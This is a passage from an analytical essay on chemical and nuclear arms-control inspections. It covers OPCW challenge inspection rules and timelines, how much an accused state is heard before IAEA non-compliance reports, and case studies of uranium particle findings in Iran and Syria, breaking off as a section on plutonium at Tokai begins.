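Suppose a neighbouring government believes there is mustard gas in a warehouse ten kilometres from the ink factory. The warehouse appears in no declaration, so routine inspectors have never visited it. The neighbour can request a challenge inspection but must give the reasons for its suspicion. The secretariat could not start one itself. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the Director-General reminded members that the secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation".

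The request goes to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The Council has twelve hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, which requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state takes part in the decision. If both have seats, 31 of the other 39 members must agree to stop the inspection, so any nine of them can let it proceed by not voting. An accused government therefore has little hope of preventing an inspection by lobbying, unless the request is plainly absurd.

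| Stage | Latest time allowed | What the inspected state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Council vote to stop the request | 12 hours after the Council receives it | Nothing; it has no vote |
| Notice of the inspection and its location | 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | Prepare officials and site staff |
| Records of vehicles leaving the site begin | 12 hours after arrival | Collect the first records itself |
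| Team reaches the edge of the site | 36 hours after arrival | Propose a different boundary |
| Access inside the requested boundary | 108 hours after arrival | Negotiate what inspectors see |
| End of the inspection | 84 hours of inspection | Agree to an extension, or refuse one |
| Closing meeting | 24 hours after the inspection ends | Clear up ambiguities in the preliminary findings |
| Preliminary report | 72 hours after the team returns to its base | Read it, as the requesting state and the Council also can |
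| Draft final report | 20 days after the inspection ends | Propose changes and identify confidential information |
| Final report | 30 days after the inspection ends | Send the Council its own assessment |

If every step took as long as the rules allow, inspectors would enter the warehouse four and a half days after landing and finish three and a half days later. The final report would come 38 days after they landed.

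The obvious weakness is the first four and a half days, when a guilty government could clear the warehouse. The team therefore monitors the exits and can inspect departing vehicles, but people leaving on foot or in their own cars are exempt. They could easily take out a notebook or a small flask, though several tonnes of mustard gas would be hard to remove.

Disputing the boundary gains the inspected state less than it might seem to. The state may propose its own line, which becomes final if there is no agreement within 72 hours of the team's arrival at the site. But that line must contain the whole area that the neighbour asked to inspect, and the 108-hour limit for access to that area keeps running during the dispute.

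Once inspectors are inside, the two sides negotiate what the team will see, a process the Convention calls managed access. The state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Officials can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers or let inspectors pick a limited number of rooms at random. They can also restrict laboratory tests to showing whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. This would protect the recipe for an ordinary commercial product, but it would also miss an unlisted poison.

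The state must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the accusation. If officials cover a machine in the warehouse, they might lift part of the sheet or let an inspector look in from the doorway. Article IX describes demonstrating compliance as both a right and an obligation, so the state makes much of its defence during the inspection, well before anyone drafts a report. The team will also assess how much access it received, so if a state covers everything to protect its secrets, the Council will read about it.

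### Changing the draft instead of adding to it

Suppose inspectors find traces of thiodiglycol in the dust of a warehouse. Mustard gas breaks down into thiodiglycol when it reacts with water, so the result is consistent with a neighbouring state's suspicion that the warehouse held mustard gas. Thiodiglycol is also used in ink, so the result is equally consistent with the inspected government's explanation that an ink factory kept spare drums of it there until March.

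If this were a routine inspection, the government could write its explanation in an annex. Here it can ask the secretariat to add a sentence to the report itself, saying that, according to delivery records, drums of the chemical were in the warehouse. The secretariat makes the final decision. If the records look genuine, the added sentence improves the report. If the government asks the secretariat to delete the test result, the secretariat should refuse.

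When a state's comments are attached to the report, readers can see exactly where it disagrees, and the inspectors' wording stays unchanged. If the secretariat accepts a change to the draft, that change becomes part of its own findings, and Part X does not require the final report to mark which sentences came from the inspected state. The change therefore carries more authority than an attached comment would, even if it is misleading.

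The report's wording matters even more because it describes the findings only in general terms. Detailed information about the suspected breach goes into an appendix that stays inside the secretariat. Council members would probably read that the team had found traces of a chemical "consistent with" mustard gas, or "consistent with" stored ink ingredients, without seeing the full laboratory data.

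The state may also identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that it does not want the secretariat to circulate. Under the Convention's confidentiality rules, information that a state supplies about itself is confidential if the state says so. The secretariat can still release it through approved procedures where the Convention requires, so the state has a strong claim to protection but cannot block every release.

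The comment period is short and has no fixed length. If the draft arrives on the twentieth day and the final report is due on the thirtieth, the state and the secretariat share ten days. A government that used nine would leave the secretariat one day to check the government's drum records. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* omits several words from the paragraph that sets the 30-day deadline, so the 30 days seem to run from the report's "further distribution". The OPCW's text and a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists both count from the end of the inspection. The same US site's *Part II General Rules of Verification* also omits the phrase on what a routine report covers.

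A state that fails to persuade the secretariat can still put its own assessment to the Council. The Council reviews whether there was a breach, whether the inspection request fell within the Convention, and whether the requesting state abused its right to make one. If it finds abuse, the Council considers whether the requesting state should pay some of the costs. An innocent government can therefore argue that the request was abusive as well as deny the charge, although a mistaken request is not necessarily abusive.

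Part XI of the annex sets different rules for investigations of alleged use. The secretariat sends both the preliminary and the final report to the Council and all members, and Part XI does not provide for the inspected state to see a draft. Because Part II fills gaps in the special rules, the state could argue that it may still attach comments. But it would have no clear right to propose changes to the text, even though these may be the most serious cases.

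### The observer and what the accuser learns

An observer represents the state that made the accusation and requested the inspection. That state names the observer in its request and may choose one of its own nationals or a national of another member state. The observer is not part of the inspection team, which cannot include nationals of either the requesting or the inspected state.

The inspected state should accept the observer "as a rule", but it can refuse. The final report must record any refusal, and the rules attach no other penalty. A government that expects a hostile neighbour to send a spy as its observer may therefore prefer to refuse. The neighbour could make refusal harder to justify by naming someone from a country on good terms with both.

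An observer whom the inspected state has accepted may still see little of the site. The observer may go to the site's boundary, but beyond it has access only "as granted by the inspected State Party". The state must, however, allow inspectors the greatest degree of access that its constitution and its legitimate secrets permit. An observer might therefore wait at the gate while the inspectors take dust from the warehouse floor. Observers have most of the inspectors' diplomatic protections, but not those for samples and equipment, so any dust they carried home would not have the same protection.

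An observer at the gate still has three rights. The observer can talk to the requesting state's embassy throughout the inspection, using a means of communication that the inspected state must provide. The observer can also recommend steps, such as testing the warehouse drains, which the team follows as far as it thinks appropriate. Finally, the team must keep the observer informed about the conduct of the inspection and its findings.

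If the team found thiodiglycol on 2 June, the neighbouring government could know that afternoon. If the team completed the inspection on 3 June, the accused state would have the preliminary findings in writing by 4 June. If the team was back at its base on 5 June, it would submit its preliminary report by 8 June, and both governments and the Council would receive copies soon afterwards. The accused state might not see the draft final report until 23 June, three weeks after its accuser could have learned about the thiodiglycol.

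During those weeks the neighbour could brief its allies and ask them to support a finding of breach. The accused state could brief its own allies, since it was present when the inspectors took the sample. But even if innocent, it would be at a disadvantage, because it could not say what the secretariat would finally conclude about the drums and might find that other governments had already made up their minds.

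Still, the observer makes it harder for the inspected state to weaken a finding quietly. Only that state receives the draft final report for comment. If the thiodiglycol appeared in the preliminary report but was gone by 3 July, the neighbour would notice and could ask the Council why. The observer's account might also include details missing from the preliminary report, which would otherwise be the neighbour's only source.

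Keeping what an observer learns secret depends largely on the requesting government. OPCW staff sign individual secrecy agreements, but observers are not staff. Member states must respect the confidentiality level of any information they receive from the organisation. This duty presumably covers what the team tells the observer, but it would be hard to enforce if a newspaper quoted an unnamed official.

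### Rehearsals for a procedure nobody has used

No state requested a challenge inspection or a formal investigation of alleged use between the Convention's entry into force in 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members instead asked for special operations in countries including Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The dispute over the OPCW's report on Douma, in Syria, arose from one of these operations, so it provides little direct evidence about Part X.

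Governments may hesitate to request a challenge inspection because it also carries risks for the accuser. The accuser has to reveal at least some of the grounds for its suspicion, and a search that finds nothing could make a guilty state look innocent. Governments may also hesitate partly because the special operations gave them what they wanted with less confrontation.

The existing practice comes from trial inspections. While diplomats were negotiating the Convention, Britain and several other governments staged inspections at their own military and chemical sites to see whether they could admit inspectors without exposing secrets. These trials helped to develop managed access. They could test shrouds and escorts fairly well, but they were less useful for testing how a state might dispute a report, because a government that volunteers for an exercise has no violation to hide and little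 reason to contest the wording.

The secretariat now rehearses mainly by training inspectors. In May 2025, 13 of them practised challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use in Slovakia, using live chemical agents. Sixteen people attended a workshop on the practical side of both procedures in December 2024, and 18 inspectors took a course in diplomatic negotiation that included role-playing. The OPCW describes no exercise devoted to the exchange over a draft report, though the workshop may have touched on it.

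Its update also suggests that an inspection team could be delayed before the timetable starts. By 31 May 2025, 51 member states had not designated points of entry for inspectors, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. Only 51 had supplied permanent clearance numbers for the special flights a team might need. Most of the early deadlines run from the team's arrival, so a state could gain time by making it hard for the team to get there. Staff turnover is another problem. Inspectors normally leave after seven years at most, although members agreed in 2024 to let the organisation rehire some of them.

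### The nuclear test ban's shorter deadlines

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, has many similar provisions but shorter deadlines. A state must answer a request for clarification within 48 hours, rather than the ten days allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The shorter limit makes sense because some evidence of an underground explosion, such as aftershocks and short-lived radioactive gases, soon fades.

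The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's rules on starting an inspection protect the accused state more than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. At least 30 of the 51 members of the test-ban treaty's Executive Council must vote for an on-site inspection, whereas the chemical weapons Council can only vote to stop one. The observer rules are nearly the same in both treaties. The inspected state should normally accept an observer, and the report records a refusal. Under the test-ban treaty, however, the state must announce its decision within 12 hours of the Council's approval, and several requesting states together may send no more than three observers.

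The test-ban treaty combines the two ways of commenting that the Chemical Weapons Convention keeps largely apart. The inspected state has 48 hours to comment on a draft report. The Director-General must incorporate its proposed changes wherever possible and must attach its comments and explanations to the final report, so readers could see the state's case in its own words even where the Director-General had rejected it. Under these rules, the government with the warehouse would have a fixed period to comment and a guarantee that its drum records would be attached, but it would have only two days to find them.

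## Three views of how far a state should be heard before a report

An inspected state has two days to comment on a draft report under the nuclear test-ban treaty, and a few days to comment on one after a chemical challenge inspection. Under nuclear safeguards, it has no right to see a draft. The rules differ partly because people disagree about when inspectors have heard enough from the state. Some would hear the state fully before anyone reports, some would report promptly and let the state answer at the same time, and some would let the secretariat decide the timing. Most of the argument concerns the IAEA, which has handled more non-compliance than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined, as Findlay notes in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015).

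Suppose that on 1 April inspectors find 300 grams of undeclared enriched uranium in a safe at a university laboratory. Officials say that a professor who retired in 1994 must have left it there, and they ask for time to search the university's archives. The IAEA Board next meets in June.

### Hearing the state before anyone reports

The practical argument for waiting is that the state holds most of the evidence. Only the university has the professor's notebooks and purchase records. If the Director General reports the uranium in June and a delivery note from 1988 explaining it turns up in July, the governors will already have spent a meeting on fears of a weapons programme that never existed.

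A report can also do damage that a later correction cannot undo. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites a day later. In *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, Alvira (2026) cites reports that Israel timed the strikes to follow the resolution and used it to justify going to war. Alvira stresses that a non-compliance finding does not prove that a state has a secret weapons programme. If governments treat it as proof anyway, inspectors have a strong reason to be sure of their facts before they report.

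But Iran is a poor example of a state that was not heard. Ford (2020), then a US assistant secretary of state, writes in *Iranian Nuclear Safeguards Concerns and the Integrity of the IAEA Safeguards System* that inspectors collected the first of the disputed uranium particles in February 2019. Iran therefore had more than six years to explain them.

A more general argument comes from administrative law, which in many countries requires a public authority to tell people what it suspects and listen to their answer before deciding against them. Lawyers who write about "global administrative law" want international organisations to meet similar standards, including notice, a hearing, reasons and some form of review. An inspected state has very little access to review, since it cannot take a finding on diversion to arbitration. A proper hearing beforehand would partly make up for that.

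One objection is that the Director General only reports and the Board decides, so a hearing before the Board should be enough. The English Court of Appeal dealt with a similar question in the early 1970s, when government inspectors were investigating companies run by the publisher Robert Maxwell. It held that inspectors who only report can still ruin a reputation, and so must give people a fair chance to answer criticism. It later held that the inspectors did not have to show Maxwell their provisional conclusions. By that standard, the government with the uranium could explain the safe before June but could not insist on reading the draft.

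A hearing is also of little use to a state that does not know the evidence. Findlay thinks an accused state is right to want to see as much of the case against it as possible so that it can respond. But the IAEA sometimes relies on intelligence from other governments, and publishing it could endanger a human source. Findlay adds that the secretariat cannot assume such intelligence is true and should be wary of why governments supply it. A state may therefore have the greatest need to see the evidence when it comes from foreign intelligence, which the agency is least able to share.

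Inspection also depends on consent. Findlay observes that governments fear frivolous, malicious or retaliatory accusations, and know that any procedure they design for others may one day apply to them. If innocent mistakes regularly reached the Board, some governments would probably become less willing to grant the wider access that the Additional Protocol allows.

Some legal critics argue that consent also limits what the agency may ask. In a debate that Ford (2012) reprinted in *IAEA Legal Standards*, the American law professor Daniel Joyner argued that the IAEA could lawfully judge only whether Iran had diverted its declared nuclear material. He said the agency had no authority to look for undeclared material or weapons research, because it is not a "general policeman" of nuclear law. Andreas Persbo replied that Iran's safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, declared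 or not. He compared the agency to a tax inspector, who checks whether a return is complete as well as whether the sums are right.

Persbo has the stronger argument, since an inspectorate confined to declared material would miss anything a state chose not to declare. Joyner was arguing about the agency's mandate and did not ask for a right of reply, but his argument helps the case for one, because a state that thinks a question is outside the agreement would want to say so before the answer appears in a report. A state can also use such an objection to hide undeclared activity. In *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA*, Ford (2012) recalls that Iran once denied that inspectors had any right to visit a workshop, on the grounds that it had no undeclared nuclear material. Samples from the workshop were later found to contain enriched uranium.

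Iran's published comments suggest what a state might say if it could see a draft. Responding to the Director General's report of 31 May 2025, Iran wrote that its security authorities had recently found further clues that sabotage or another malicious act had contaminated the sites in question. It also objected that the report covered irrelevant matters, such as enrichment to 60%, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prohibit. In comments on a companion report, Iran complained that the agency was publishing sensitive details without its consent. A year earlier, Iran (2024) had objected that the agency was mixing issues that belonged in two separate reports.

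An exchange over a draft could have settled some of these objections, since the secretariat can delete a sensitive detail or move a paragraph in an afternoon. The objection about relevance is weaker. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that the Board had asked for a broad assessment, which included the agency's ability to verify that Iran had not diverted material. The sabotage claim is the only one that would change the finding, and inspectors would struggle to test clues that turned up six years after the first samples.

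### Reporting promptly and letting the state answer alongside

Iran made all these comments without delaying a report. It asked the agency to circulate its note on the May 2025 report as an official document, as the Iranian covering letter shows, and it had issued similar notes in March and May of that year. In November, in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Iran's representative Najafi (2025) referred governors to another note. A governor can compare the accusation with the defence.

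In *More Iranian Safeguards Violations*, Christopher Ford (2009) bases his legal case for prompt reporting on the wording of the IAEA Statute, which uses "shall" rather than "may" for each step from the inspectors' report to the Board's notice to the Security Council. He regards non-compliance as a technical fact for inspectors to establish, and sees no room for the Board to decide otherwise. On this reading, the professor's forgetfulness may excuse the government, but 300 grams of uranium were still missing from its declaration.

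Some diplomats argued that the Board could report Iran whenever it liked, because the Statute sets no deadline. Ford calls this a very poor argument and suspects that its proponents wanted to prevent a report altogether. He counts three and a half years between the public exposure of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and the report to the Security Council, and he accuses the agency of breaking its own Statute for about two of those years.

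Ford's practical objection is that explanations can "serve to kill time" while a government keeps inspectors out and cleans up a site. He says that for more than a year Iran kept changing its account of the particles from 2019. Inventing a new story takes much less time than checking one. If our government blamed the professor in April, a foreign supplier in June and a mislabelled container in August, inspectors would have to start again each time.

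This objection is most convincing when a state talks but refuses access. If inspectors can seal the safe on 1 April and take samples throughout the laboratory the next day, very little evidence will be lost during a two-month search of the archives.

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wants reporting to be more routine and less dramatic. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), he proposes that any special report about a single state should count as a report of non-compliance unless the report explicitly says otherwise. He thinks the Board set bad precedents by declaring Iran and Libya non-compliant but not South Korea and Egypt, which had also failed to declare nuclear material and activities.

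He argues that states have less to fear from a report than they suppose. Libya had admitted to a nuclear weapons programme, yet in 2004 the Board reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and praised its cooperation. The Council's president welcomed that cooperation too, and by January 2008 Libya had a seat on the Council. The Board can consider a state's motives and its efforts to put things right, so it is a suitable place for a state to defend itself. Still, Libya had just given up its weapons programme and governments wanted to encourage it, so a state with less support from other governments could not count on the same treatment.

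Goldschmidt is also sceptical of governments that plead ignorance. Egypt said it had been unsure whether it had to declare small amounts of material used in research, which he calls "a weak excuse". He concedes that any one of Egypt's failures would probably not have justified a special report, but he thinks their number and the years over which they continued did. This is a good argument against letting states explain problems away one at a time. If inspectors found undeclared uranium in five laboratories over ten years and accepted each time that a professor had forgotten to declare it, the Board might never see the pattern.

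Goldschmidt anticipates an objection to his proposal. If every special report amounted to an accusation, officials might leave awkward cases for the annual Safeguards Implementation Report, which gives less detail about them. He thinks the risk is low, because no official would want to have played down the first sign of a secret programme. That may be too optimistic. An official might still play down a case to avoid the immediate dispute that reporting it would cause, since any scandal would come years later, if at all.

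Neither man would apply the same timetable to every case. When Syria refused access to suspected sites in 2008, Goldschmidt wanted the Board to demand entry and move towards a special inspection if Syria did not allow it within 30 days, whatever Syria said in the meantime. Unlike Ford, he accepts that the Board may decline to make a formal finding if the circumstances do not warrant one. For borderline problems, such as late access or unexplained material, he leaves the decision on a special report to the secretariat.

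### Leaving the timing to the secretariat

Trevor Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, would leave much more to the secretariat's judgement. He studied all eight cases it had reported to the Board and concluded that the process cannot be "machine-like and automatic". One reason is that the head of safeguards gives the Director General a monthly list of discrepancies and anomalies, most of which have ordinary causes such as broken equipment. If the Director General forwarded them all, governors would struggle to spot the few that mattered.

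A reporting threshold based on quantity would not solve the problem. In North Korea, inspectors' measurements initially differed from the government's declaration by only 60 grams of nuclear material, below the 100 grams that counted as a discrepancy. Olli Heinonen, then an inspector, wanted to tell the Director General anyway because he strongly suspected the country was hiding more. A rule requiring a report above 100 grams would have applied to the professor's 300 grams but not to North Korea's 60.

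Findlay describes how the secretariat usually proceeds. If questions on site fail to settle a problem, the safeguards department contacts the state's authorities. The Director General may then call in the ambassador, write to a minister or visit the capital. Settling the matter at a low level spares an innocent state embarrassment, and spares the agency too if its inspectors were mistaken. The Director General can also brief governors orally before putting anything in writing.

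The IAEA's lawyers gave this practice some legal support. According to the Arms Control Association, they concluded in 2003 that the Director General could decide whether and when to report non-compliance, and whether to use the word "non-compliance". They also held that the Board could choose whether to report a finding to the Security Council. Laura Rockwood, a former legal adviser at the IAEA, argues that each state's safeguards agreement governs these decisions, and that the agreements are more flexible than the Statute. She notes that some states with agreements are not members of the agency. Her opponents reply that the Statute binds the IAEA regardless of what it agrees with a state.

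John Carlson, who used to run Australia's safeguards office, suggests a compromise that would apply the Statute's strict wording to unambiguous breaches, such as a refusal to allow inspections, and the agreements' looser wording to inconclusive cases. This is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which cases are unambiguous, and an accused government will rarely agree that its case is one of them.

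Written guidelines have a similar problem. Carlson has drafted questions for officials to consider, including whether the breaches form a systematic pattern and whether the state is obstructing inspectors. Findlay likes the questions but expects accused states to dispute words such as "significant" and "systematic". Peter Jenkins, a former British governor on the Board, also warns that if non-compliance were defined precisely, a majority of governors could use the definition to avoid reporting a serious case that fell outside it. He would let the Board build up precedents, much as courts do.

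Findlay also thinks Goldschmidt's proposal would achieve little, because a Director General who wanted to avoid the label "non-compliance" could write that it did not apply. He is only half right, because a Director General can now leave the question open, but under Goldschmidt's rule would have to clear the state in writing and might have to defend that later.

The weakness of discretion is that the people who exercise it have interests of their own. Findlay admits that a Director General has a reason to hold on to a case, because reporting it brings more politics and work, often without more money. He also acknowledges that a state asking for time may be hiding or destroying evidence. Mohamed ElBaradei, the Director General from 1997 to 2009, sometimes suggested waiting until a situation was clearer. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, told Findlay that ElBaradei was right to question his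 inspectors' recommendations. But Heinonen told Findlay that the postponements gave the guilty party time to fix the problem before inspectors returned.

### Three factual disputes

None of these writers objects to asking a state for an explanation, and none would let it veto a finding. Even Iran's demand for consent covered only the publication of sensitive information, not the agency's conclusions. Evidence will not settle their legal disagreement over the word "shall", but much of the rest of their disagreement depends on three questions of fact.

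| Question | Hear the state first | Report promptly | Decide case by case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do replies correct inspectors' mistakes? | Often, and the correction should come before the report | Sometimes, but the Board can hear the correction just as well | Often in minor cases, less reliably in serious ones |
| Do replies delay findings? | A little, and the accuracy is worth it | A lot, because a guilty state will keep talking | It depends on the state's conduct, which officials can judge |
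| Does the state's influence weaken the text? | Rarely, since the secretariat can refuse changes | Too often, so the state's answer belongs in a separate document | It need not, if the Director General is competent and impartial |

A state's reply supports the case for a hearing before the report only if inspectors could check it and it prevented a mistaken report from going out. Counting how often inspectors changed their minds is not enough, because they may have accepted a false story, or the state might have been able to correct the error just as easily a week after the report.

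The length of the delay before the Board decided, in February 2006, to report Iran's case to the Security Council depends on the starting date. Ford counts three and a half years from the exposure of Natanz in August 2002. The delay was about 27 months from November 2003, when ElBaradei reported breaches by Iran, and a little over four months from the Board's formal finding in September 2005. A shorter comment period would not have prevented the Board's restraint in November 2003, which Goldschmidt attributes mainly to Iran's promises to suspend enrichment and accept more inspection as part of a deal with three European governments.

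A softer sentence in the final report does not show that the state softened it, because the new wording may be more accurate or may have come from the Director General's own office. Findlay reports that ElBaradei asked for early drafts so that he could adjust the language. To find out what the state changed, a researcher would need the draft, the state's comments and the final version.

Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on the type of case. If nine out of ten governments with a story like the professor's are telling the truth and can prove it within two months, waiting prevents nine false alarms and gives one guilty government two extra months. That is worthwhile unless the two months do more than nine times the harm of a false alarm. If only half the governments are honest, waiting is worthwhile only if the delay does less harm than a false alarm. The delay probably does little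 harm for 300 grams in a sealed safe, but it could do a great deal for a hidden enrichment plant.

A supporter of full hearings should reconsider if most useful corrections turn out to come during the inspection, well before there is a draft. Evidence that states recover quickly from mistaken reports would further weaken the case for full hearings. Ford would presumably keep his reading of the Statute whatever the evidence. But he and Goldschmidt would have less reason to oppose a short comment period if states regularly used one to supply records that inspectors could check, and kept their sites open in the meantime. Findlay's position would be weaker if Directors General had given friendly governments more time than others in similar cases, or if evidence had often disappeared while officials waited. A fixed deadline would then look better, even if it suited some cases badly.

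The evidence on discretion probably overrepresents failures, because the public seldom hears of problems settled in quiet conversation, while a failure can occupy the Board for years. The annual Safeguards Implementation Report could show how often quiet settlement works, but the IAEA distributes the full version only to its member states. Findlay wants the agency to publish it and give more detail on individual states. Goldschmidt wants it to name the states that leave problems unresolved.

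## Whether states' replies correct inspectors' mistakes

Most anomalies and discrepancies in nuclear safeguards seem to have harmless explanations. *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a 1980s study from the Pacific Northwest Laboratory in the United States, says that they "normally result from innocent causes" and that the purpose of following them up is to work out which ones matter.

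An innocent explanation for a finding does not always mean that inspectors made a mistake. Officials can call a case resolved when inspectors misread a label and the finding was wrong, when they saw something real that turned out to be harmless, or when they could not refute the state's explanation and stopped asking. In the last case, nobody has shown that the inspectors were mistaken.

### How often an alarm is innocent

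The best available count comes from *Progress in safeguards*, a 1984 article by Tempus, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department. It reports that inspectors found more than 420 discrepancies or anomalies in 1983, most of them minor. The agency obtained satisfactory explanations for all but one, which it was still investigating. Inspectors carried out 1,840 inspections that year, so there was roughly one discrepancy or anomaly for every four or five inspections.

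An IAEA booklet from 1983 lists the usual causes as printing errors, problems of interpretation, measurement errors and instrument failures. A state's reply could help with any of these. For example, an accountant can point out a misprint, and an operator can show that a scale needed recalibrating. But some of the causes lie with the agency. According to Tempus, automatic surveillance equipment failed 3.6% of the time in 1983. When a camera breaks, a state can do little except let inspectors count the fuel again.

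These figures are limited evidence because they come from the agency's own judgement of its cases. Tempus would have reported the same result even if four of the 420 explanations had been false but convincing. Inspectors fully met their goals at only 46% of the facilities they inspected in 1983, so they may have had limited means of testing some of the explanations. The count also covers only problems that inspectors noticed, so it would leave out hidden work such as Romania's reprocessing experiments of 1985.

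Following up anomalies greatly reduces the rate of false alarms. According to the IAEA booklet, the agency planned its sampling for a false alarm probability below 5% and a detection probability of 90–95%. It expected far fewer false alarms in practice, because inspectors would investigate any anomaly to rule out innocent causes. The booklet does not mention that accepting false explanations would also lower the chance of catching a diversion.

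No comparable public count seems to exist for recent years. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), a restricted document that has become public, gives the number of inspections in its opening summary (2,195) but not the number of anomalies. According to the report, the agency must have "addressed all anomalies, discrepancies and inconsistencies" before it can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. At the end of 2018, the agency had reached that conclusion for 70 states and was still evaluating another 59 with the necessary agreements.

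"Addressed" could cover a corrected misprint, a confirmed explanation or a question that inspectors decided not to pursue. The IAEA used the same wording in *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015* (2016), and it tells the public much the same in *Drawing safeguards conclusions*. Inspectors used the Additional Protocol's wider access 64 times in 2015 and 183 times in 2018, but without a breakdown, nobody outside the agency can tell how many of these visits tested a state's explanation.

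Some states do not reply in time to correct anything. Goldschmidt (2013), in *Serious Deficiencies Exposed by Latest IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report*, quotes a leaked passage about 71 states that did not give the agency timely answers to its requests for information or clarification in 2012. Several had also cooperated too little to resolve the agency's questions. Some had no working national system of nuclear accounting, or had one without enough staff, skills or independence from the plants it supervised. An honest government in that position might be unable to find the delivery note that would clear it, so these states were not necessarily hiding anything.

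### Enriched uranium in Iran, 2003 to 2008

The best-documented test of a state's explanation began with dust samples. Inspectors collect them by wiping surfaces with small cloths, and laboratories measure the mix of uranium isotopes in individual particles. A particle far too small to see can show how highly enriched the uranium is, but not how much there was or whether it was enriched in the building where the inspector found the particle.

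In 2003 the IAEA found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz, where Iran was building an enrichment plant. Iran had declared no such material, and had told inspectors that it had developed its centrifuge programme without foreign help and had not yet enriched any uranium. The particles suggested that Iran had secretly either made highly enriched uranium or obtained it from abroad.

Iran replied that the particles had come into the country on imported centrifuge parts. This was plausible, since used parts can carry dust from the plant where they last ran, but it contradicted Iran's earlier account of a home-grown programme. Inspectors then found more particles at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, where Iran had delayed sampling for months and renovated the building in the meantime. In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas between 1999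 and 2002. Its explanation for the highly enriched particles could still be true, but inspectors had already uncovered real violations by investigating them.

To test Iran's explanation, the IAEA needed samples from the supplier. Many of the parts had come from Pakistan through the smuggling network of the engineer A. Q. Khan. In May 2005 Pakistan sent centrifuge components to the IAEA, whose laboratories compared the uranium on them with the particles from Iran. If Iran's explanation was true, the uranium from both sources should have had similar isotopic signatures.

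In September 2005 the IAEA's Director General reported that the sampling results tended, on balance, to support Iran's statement that most of the highly enriched uranium was of foreign origin. The agency could not yet explain all of the contamination, particularly some of the low-enriched particles. The inspectors had been right that highly enriched uranium was present, but Iran's reply corrected the inference that Iran had made it, at least for most of the particles.

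In a related case, the agency had found enriched uranium particles on vacuum equipment at a technical university in Tehran. Iran said the equipment had picked them up through contact with its centrifuge work. The agency compared the particles with contamination on Pakistani-made components in Iran and studied Iran's supporting documents. In February 2008 it concluded that the explanation was "not inconsistent" with the agency's data and that the question was no longer outstanding "at this stage", though it would keep looking for corroboration.

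This conclusion is weaker than the 2005 one, although both rested on comparing particles. The agency had established that the university's equipment could have become contaminated in the way Iran described, but it had not ruled out other ways.

Iran also corrected a straightforward mistake by the agency. The Director General's report of June 2004 criticised Iran for not disclosing that it had imported magnets for an advanced type of centrifuge. Iran produced a recording of an interview from that January in which a contractor had told inspectors about the imports, and the agency acknowledged its error. Iran could probably have corrected this in an exchange over a draft, before the governors read the report. The correction did not answer the larger question of what Iran had done with its advanced centrifuge design.

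### The 84% particles at Fordow

On 21 January 2023 inspectors made an unannounced visit to Fordow, an underground Iranian enrichment plant. They found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling the agency. Samples they took the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared that it was enriching uranium there to no more than 60%. Uranium for weapons is typically enriched to about 90%, so the particles raised an obvious suspicion that Iran had begun to make weapons material or had practised doing so.

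Iran answered that the enrichment level had fluctuated unintentionally, either when it started producing uranium enriched to 60% at Fordow in November 2022 or when staff replaced a cylinder that fed gas into the centrifuges. This is technically possible, because when less gas flows into a group of centrifuges, they separate it more thoroughly and can briefly produce uranium more highly enriched than the operators intended.

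A short, deliberate experiment could leave the same dust. Inspectors were better able to check whether Iran had collected a quantity of such uranium, and Director General Rafael Grossi said in March that they had found no build-up of material at that level. At the end of May, the agency reported that it had evaluated further information from Iran, found it not inconsistent with Iran's explanation, and had no further questions at that stage.

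The inspectors' measurement was therefore correct. Iran's reply did make it less likely that Iran was producing weapons material, because a state doing that would need kilograms, not a few particles. But the claim that the fluctuation was an accident still rests on Iran's word and on operating data that Iran supplied. The reply also did not excuse the altered connections, which Iran should have reported to the agency beforehand.

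Passing a test can confirm a state's explanation or merely fail to disprove it, depending on how often a false explanation would also pass. Suppose the agency initially thinks the explanation is as likely to be true as false, and runs a test that a true explanation passes 95% of the time. If a false one would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the explanation is true to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. If a false one would pass 60% of the time, the probability rises only to about 61%. Matching particles to a supplier's components is closer to the stricter test, and checking that a fluctuation could have happened is closer to the looser one. An official could accurately describe a pass on either test as consistent with the state's account.

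Inspectors sometimes reject a state's explanation. In 2008 they found processed uranium particles at Dair Alzour in Syria, where Israel had bombed a building the year before. Syria said the uranium had come from the Israeli missiles. The agency examined the particles' composition and shape, found that they did not look like the remains of uranium munitions, and judged Syria's account unlikely. The IAEA report for 2018 still described the building as very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared, and recorded that Syria had still not responded to calls for cooperation.

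That makes the Iranian results somewhat more credible, because the agency did not automatically accept contamination as an explanation and was prepared to tell a government that its explanation did not fit the physics.

### Plutonium at Tokai

Plutonium twice seemed to be missing from a plant at Japan's nuclear centre at Tokai, and the two cases ended differently. They also show that material balance calculations can leave questions unresolved when the material is hard to weigh.

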